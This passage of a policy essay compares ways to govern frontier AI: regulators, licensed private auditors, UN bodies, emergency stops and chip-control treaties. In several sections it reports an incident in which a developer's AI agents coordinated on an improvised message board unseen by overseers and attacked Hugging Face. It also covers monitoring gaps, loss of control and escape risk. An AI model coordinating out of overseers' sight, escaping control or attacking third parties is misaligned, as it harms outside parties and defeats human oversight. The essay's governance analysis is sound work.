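Legislatures are better at setting a general limit than at judging a single model. They also fail to fund things they support. Ball's example is the US agency that enforces limits on chip exports. Congress often backed those limits with votes from both parties, but it left the agency short of money and dependent on old computer systems. A legislature that wanted to control frontier AI would need technical staff on public salaries, regular reports from developers and a budget for enforcement, and it would still represent only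 its own country.

### Regulators and courts

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to withdraw them from the European market, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. National governments nominate the commissioners, the European Parliament can dismiss them as a group, and companies can challenge their decisions in court. The Commission therefore meets far more of the procedural tests than any company board does.

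The Commission can take a model off sale in France, but it has no inspectors who could enter a Californian data centre and stop a training run. It also depends heavily on what companies write down. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document meant to comply with the EU's code of practice and California's law. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of OpenAI's older voluntary framework because it omits a promise to stop development when a model reaches critical capability. OpenAI can be penalised under California's law for violating the new document, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Regulators therefore need the power to set the minimum content of these documents.

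Courts can help people whom regulators overlook, but usually only after they have been harmed. Ball cites estimates that about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

### Private auditors with a public licence

Ball proposes to combine private inspectors with public oversight:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies, which must have technical skill and be independent of the industry.
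2. A developer can choose to join one. The body publishes safety standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. In return, people cannot sue the developer for injuries or losses that others cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the standards. If the body itself is negligent, the commission can cancel its licence, and all its clients lose their protection.

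The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the laxest body. If companies A and B share a careless auditor and B's model causes a disaster, A could lose its protection too.

Ball opposes a single government regulator partly because of lobbying. He worries less that AI companies could capture it than that professions threatened by AI, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, could all press it to slow the technology down. He argues that several private bodies could compete on cost, try different methods and buy new technology faster than a government agency. On lawsuits, he points out that nobody can sue a telephone company for fraud that a criminal committed over its lines.

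Supporters of liability disagree. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Ball cites, has proposed using lawsuits to reduce catastrophic risk, and Ball's scheme would remove some of the legal pressure on developers. But victims of a model that escaped from its own developer could still sue, so the scheme would not have protected OpenAI from liability for the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers would also choose their own inspectors, which is a harder problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed. Ball's shared penalty partly addresses this, but he admits it is blunt. If one auditor covered most frontier developers, the commission might hesitate to remove their protection all at once. Ball expects philanthropists to fund private governance generously,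 which would make it less dependent on developers but could make it dependent on donors.

Audits can also come too late. Ball notes that companies update models almost weekly, so a yearly audit would directly examine about one version in fifty. He would have auditors examine the whole company and its working methods, which suits frequent updates better, and use AI to monitor the company between audits.

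Ball's scheme would be voluntary, so a developer that did not fear lawsuits could stay out. Illinois has passed an audit law, so companies there face a legal duty. The White House accord of September 2026 also supports outside checks, but it is voluntary, so a company could abandon them without breaking the law.

### International bodies

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence about AI without prescribing policy, and a regular dialogue for governments to discuss what to do. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has the power to inspect data centres or stop training runs.

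In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues described the international rules as overlapping arrangements with no central institution. The new UN bodies have not changed that, but they give countries without a frontier developer a place to speak. The panel could also produce estimates that rival governments trust more than each other's. To decide anything, an international body would need inspectors, access to secret sites and some penalty for refusal, and the states with the most advanced AI would have to agree to all three.

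### Dividing the decision

A country could divide the job among several bodies. Legislators would set the acceptable level of risk, experts would estimate the actual risk, and an independent agency would check the safeguards. An official could order an emergency stop, but it would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

A published limit on risk has a precedent. In 1988, after a public inquiry into a nuclear power station, Britain's safety regulator published 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that a large industrial plant should impose on any member of the public. The comparison with AI is imperfect because engineers have long records of how pumps and valves fail, but no comparable record for an AI system more capable than any before it.

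Emergency powers can also have expiry dates. A French government can declare a state of emergency for 12 days, after which it needs parliament's consent. Parliament extended the emergency of November 2015 six times, for almost two years, and then put versions of some of the emergency powers into ordinary law. The deadlines made legislators vote in public but did not prevent repeated extensions. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand.

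### One training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a much more capable model under this arrangement.

1. The legislature has already set a limit. A run may go ahead if the chance of a severe escape is no higher than 0.1%.
2. Three teams of experts study the plan separately. They estimate the chance at 0.02%, 0.08% and 0.5%.
3. Inspectors check that the promised safeguards exist and try to break through them.
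4. Training begins. In the sixth week an agent reaches the live internet, and the chief inspector orders a 30-day stop.
5. The developer makes repairs, the inspectors test them, and the legislature decides whether to renew the stop.

The first weakness is that the limit applies to each run separately. If developers carry out 40 runs a year, each with a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one severe escape that year is 3.9%. Legislators who wanted to keep the total yearly risk below 0.1% would have to limit the number of runs or set a much lower limit for each.

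The outcome again depends on which average is used, because the run would be allowed under the median estimate of 0.08% but forbidden under the mean of 0.2%. The law would have to specify in advance which average to use and who chooses the teams.

Inspectors may not learn of a problem in time. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its tests three days later. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on those tests. An inspector relying on those systems for alerts would have received none, so the agency would need its own monitoring and a rule requiring company staff to report such incidents immediately.

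The emergency stop could end too early or last too long. If it expires after 30 days, the developer's allies could end it just by delaying a vote. If it continues until the legislature lifts it, one inspector could close a company for months because legislators were busy with something else. A better rule might let the stop expire only after the repairs pass a test, with a quick appeal to a court if the inspectors refuse to test them.

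### When events move faster than the procedure

The objection that politics is too slow is much weaker if a limit is set in advance, as an assembly's standing rules are, because an inspector could apply it at once.

The July attack also suggests that failing to recognise a danger can be a bigger problem than slow procedures. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, but nobody who could have stopped the tests seems to have understood what the messages meant. After the attack, the company took another week to realise that its own models were responsible.

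The objection is stronger when AI changes faster than the rules. OpenAI's voluntary framework of April 2025 listed no safeguards for a model with critical capabilities, because the company planned to add them before building one. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in that category before updating the framework. A law could prevent this by requiring a developer to stop whenever its model went beyond what the rules covered. That would sometimes delay a harmless model, but the alternative is to let the developer write new rules for a model it already wants to release.

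### Losing the ability to stop

In *The Closing Window*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that a government that waits for better evidence may lose the ability to act on it. The institute has long warned of extinction from AI. Barnett considers a treaty under which states would ban training runs above a certain size, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another's compliance.

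Such a treaty would work only while dangerous models need many chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, in two years it would need about 11,000 at the slow rate or 28 at the fast one. Governments could probably find 11,000 chips in a data centre, but 28 would fit in an ordinary office.

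Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, nobody has a reliable way to prove to other states that every copy is gone, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates five of them, including this one, as almost impossible to reverse. He rates only four as reversible, among them governments' refusal to accept inspections, since a president can change his mind about that next year.

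Barnett therefore wants governments to keep their options open now by tracking chips, building location checks into new ones, funding research on monitoring and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. He thinks the burden of these measures would be small compared with the harm of losing control, and none would itself halt development.

This is a good argument for keeping records and requiring reports, which commit nobody to a pause. It is a weaker argument for Barnett's more intrusive proposals. He would limit how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and have them rent computing power from large companies, which would make those companies more powerful. A system that can stop dangerous training could also help a government stop its political opponents or commercial rivals, so the law would have to specify who controls it before anyone built it. Barnett admits that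 nobody can identify the point of no return, which is a reason to act early but also means that nobody can say when the precautions have become excessive.

Ball doubts that anyone could gain complete control over AI development, and thinks many people would not want anyone to have it. A treaty might still be worthwhile even if it only slowed the most dangerous projects, but perhaps not if it drove them into secret laboratories.

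### States left out of the agreement

Barnett thinks a treaty could start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. Most of the world's governments would then be asked to accept limits that two countries had negotiated. Under the all-affected principle, their people would have a claim to a say in those limits, and the governments may refuse to cooperate.

Nuclear treaties offer evidence on both sides. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But both had negotiated the terms. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries could keep nuclear weapons, and the others would go without them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Most countries joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal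 in 2003. All four now have nuclear weapons.

An AI treaty would need a similar bargain but might tolerate fewer holdouts, because a single model could be copied and spread everywhere. Barnett's plan would benefit countries by letting them keep using existing safe models. But if they had to rent computing power from abroad, another government could cut them off, as the US Commerce Department did to foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. They would have more reason to join if the treaty guaranteed their access, let their experts take part in inspections and gave them a vote on changes to the limit. These terms would not persuade a government that expected to win a war with unrestricted AI.
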